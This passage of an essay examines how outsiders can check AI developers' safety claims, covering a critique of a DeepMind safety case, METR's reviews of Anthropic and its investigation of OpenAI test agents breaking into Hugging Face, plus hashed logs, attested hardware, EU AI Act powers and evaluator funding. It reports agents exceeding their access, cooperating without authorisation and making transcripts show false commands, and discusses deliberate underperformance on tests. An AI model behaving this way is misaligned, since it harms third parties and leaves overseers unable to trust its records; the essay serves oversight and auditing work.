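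The reviewers could still check the reasoning. DeepMind's argument depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and the reviewers found only a short analogy supporting it. They looked for counterexamples and cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. This required access to a powerful system whose ordinary controls failed, but no stealth. Their other main example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through faulty code in 2012, well below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion for severe harm.

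The reviewers also found moderate support for the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. An evaluator could therefore accept the first claim and reject the second. The reviewers found no proof that would rule out Gemini having deliberately done badly on the tests. They did not try to estimate confidence in the whole case because too many objections remained unresolved.

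One of their counter-arguments is that good test scores can't show that a company will keep its oversight in place under commercial pressure, or that the people who ran the tests were competent. The safety case had no evidence on either point.

The review is itself biased, because the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to counter the developer's bias towards finding it safe. They applied the standard for a deployment decision to what may have been a research document. Some of their objections might have disappeared if DeepMind had been there to answer them. They praise DeepMind for publishing a case clear enough to criticise, and attribute the case's gaps to the state of the field.

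Much of the four person-months went on reconstructing analyses that DeepMind may already have had. With closer contact, the reviewers could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. But they also found the reconstruction useful, because reviewers who work out the risks for themselves first are less likely to adopt the developer's view. They recommend that developers supply:

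- the decision the case supports, the version it covers, and the changes that would make it invalid;
- a description of the system, its users, its permissions and the oversight it will operate under;
- the hazard log, the targets for reducing risk and the analysis of how serious a failure would be;
- the full design of each test, including the prompts, tools, thresholds and precautions against deliberate underperformance;
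- the remaining doubts and the weakest parts of the argument;
- sample logs, failures and near misses, with evidence that the safeguards operated.

Ideally, trusted reviewers could run tests on the system themselves, but the reviewers think meaningful scrutiny is possible without this. If a document is confidential, they want the developer to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

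### What METR could see

METR has had much closer contact with developers than the DeepMind reviewers had. Its two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports mainly assessed the company's argument. In August 2026 it also published an investigation of a July incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms they worked under.

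| | Anthropic, October 2025 | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main material | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers, one staff interview | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, six days on site |
| Taken largely on the company's word | Estimates of the growth in training compute | Private answers that led METR to drop or soften objections | How OpenAI had assembled the data |
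| Control over publication | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing | Anthropic could veto the review, and METR reworded one point | OpenAI could redact non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |

In the March review, METR reduced the severity of some objections after private correspondence with Anthropic. For example, METR had wanted more information about an automated scan for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic supplied it and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, though a basic human review suggested that those environments were no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Readers can't examine most of the information that satisfied METR.

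In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that one of its own experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at a worrying task than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Both reactions were sensible, because an admitted error is evidence about the result and about the people who produced it.

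METR's overall agreement with Anthropic also rested partly on evidence from outside the company's report. Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. The review therefore came too late to inform the original launch. METR later reused the answers it had received for the March review in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a different part of Anthropic's safety evidence. If one of those answers was wrong, both reviews may share the error.

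At OpenAI, METR saw far more of the raw record but had a narrower scope. OpenAI chose the dates and limited the investigation to seven questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. The first visit was meant to last two days. After METR raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

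METR found that many agents had cooperated in ways their developers had not authorised. Three people could not read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. They therefore still had to trust a grader, even with access to the raw logs.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company drew on METR's work in its analysis and engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it. Because OpenAI drew on METR's work, agreement between their reports does not amount to two independent confirmations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

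Evaluators can get better terms from companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had before. The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases or at least review the investigations.

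### Tamper-evident records

Raw logs are useful only if nobody has rewritten them. A tamper-evident record lets an outsider detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that has the same hash as the first.

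Before the first run of the scope test, the developer could send the evaluator hashes of the task files, the labelling rule and the exclusion rule, while keeping the files private. When the evaluator later receives the files, they can recalculate the hashes to check that nothing has changed. This would stop staff from writing the exclusion rule after seeing the results, but they could still have tried several sets of tasks in secret and sent the hashes of the set with the fewest violations. To prevent this, the evaluator can wait for the hashes and then choose at random which tasks the agent will attempt, or add their own tasks.

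A log needs a chain of hashes. The software calculates each new hash from the latest entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone deletes the entry for run 300, every later hash changes. The developer could recalculate the whole chain to hide the deletion, so someone outside the company should receive the latest hash at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. Staff can also sign entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the key holder approved the entry, but not that they read it first.

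Hashing and signing a transcript doesn't help if an entry was false when the software recorded it. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. A small share of the transcripts METR evaluated were false in places. If OpenAI had hashed and signed those transcripts, the signatures would have been valid even though some of the commands were false. The logging software therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't reach, and an outsider should try to make it record false entries before anyone relies on it.

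Attested hardware can show which program produced a result. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If the program also hashes its inputs and outputs, the evaluator can confirm, for example, that an agreed grading program counted four violations in a particular set of transcripts. The evaluator doesn't need to see the transcripts. A similar arrangement could let an outsider test a model without taking a copy of it or revealing the test questions to the developer.

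Even with attestation, the evaluator has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip, and researchers have found serious flaws in such chips. Attestation also doesn't guarantee that the transcripts are complete or that customers will get the same agent. Most importantly, it shows only that someone ran a stated procedure on stated inputs. A grading model that misses half of all violations will still do so on attested hardware. If the tasks give the agent no reason to overstep, the result will be uninformative even if the attestation is sound.

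### What the rules let an evaluator examine

METR and the DeepMind reviewers saw what the companies chose to show them. The European Commission can demand more. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026.

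An expert with these powers could rerun the scope test instead of relying only on the company's report. But the two articles concern documents, information and the model, and do not mention interviews with staff. The expert could demand the log of exclusions, but might need the company's cooperation to question the analyst who made them.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). An auditor of internal controls should examine processes as well as reports, for example by checking whether anyone reviewed the exclusions. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the auditor's access depends on each company.

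Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could get closest to the people who produce the evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Such evaluators might see a disagreement over a label as it happens, which is much harder to reconstruct from documents months later, but they may also come to share their colleagues' assumptions. Their value will depend on whether they can choose whom to question and publish objections without the company's approval. These pledges will remain untested until a company lets its evaluators publish something it would have preferred to keep quiet.

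### Who pays the evaluator

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. METR used this free access for the investigation itself, so it is less worrying than a fee would be.

Evaluators probably depend on companies more for access than for money. METR writes that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says this affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its main conclusions. The admission makes METR more credible, but readers can't assume that METR would have chosen the same wording if its access had been guaranteed.

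The ISA Working Group expects an assessor's client to be able to comment on reports, but not to veto them or require changes. Anthropic's right to veto the March review did not meet this standard, and METR says it wants to limit companies to redactions in future. But Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared.

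Suppose a reviewer would criticise 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, and the company vetoes half of all critical reviews. No review then appears for 40% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones. Someone who knew about the review and initially gave the system a 50% chance of being safe should lower that to 11% when no review appears. Someone who had never heard of the review would learn nothing. Evaluators who can't remove a veto should therefore at least insist on announcing the review before it starts.

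Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a regulator would choose the evaluators and pay them from it. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work. The evaluators would still need a legal right of access, or a developer could punish a critical report by shutting them out next time. Government institutes don't need fees from developers, but they can be shut out in the same way wherever access is voluntary, and their own government may want a particular answer. Anyone relying on an outside evaluation should find out who chose the evaluators, who set the questions, and whether the evaluators could expect to be invited back after a critical report.
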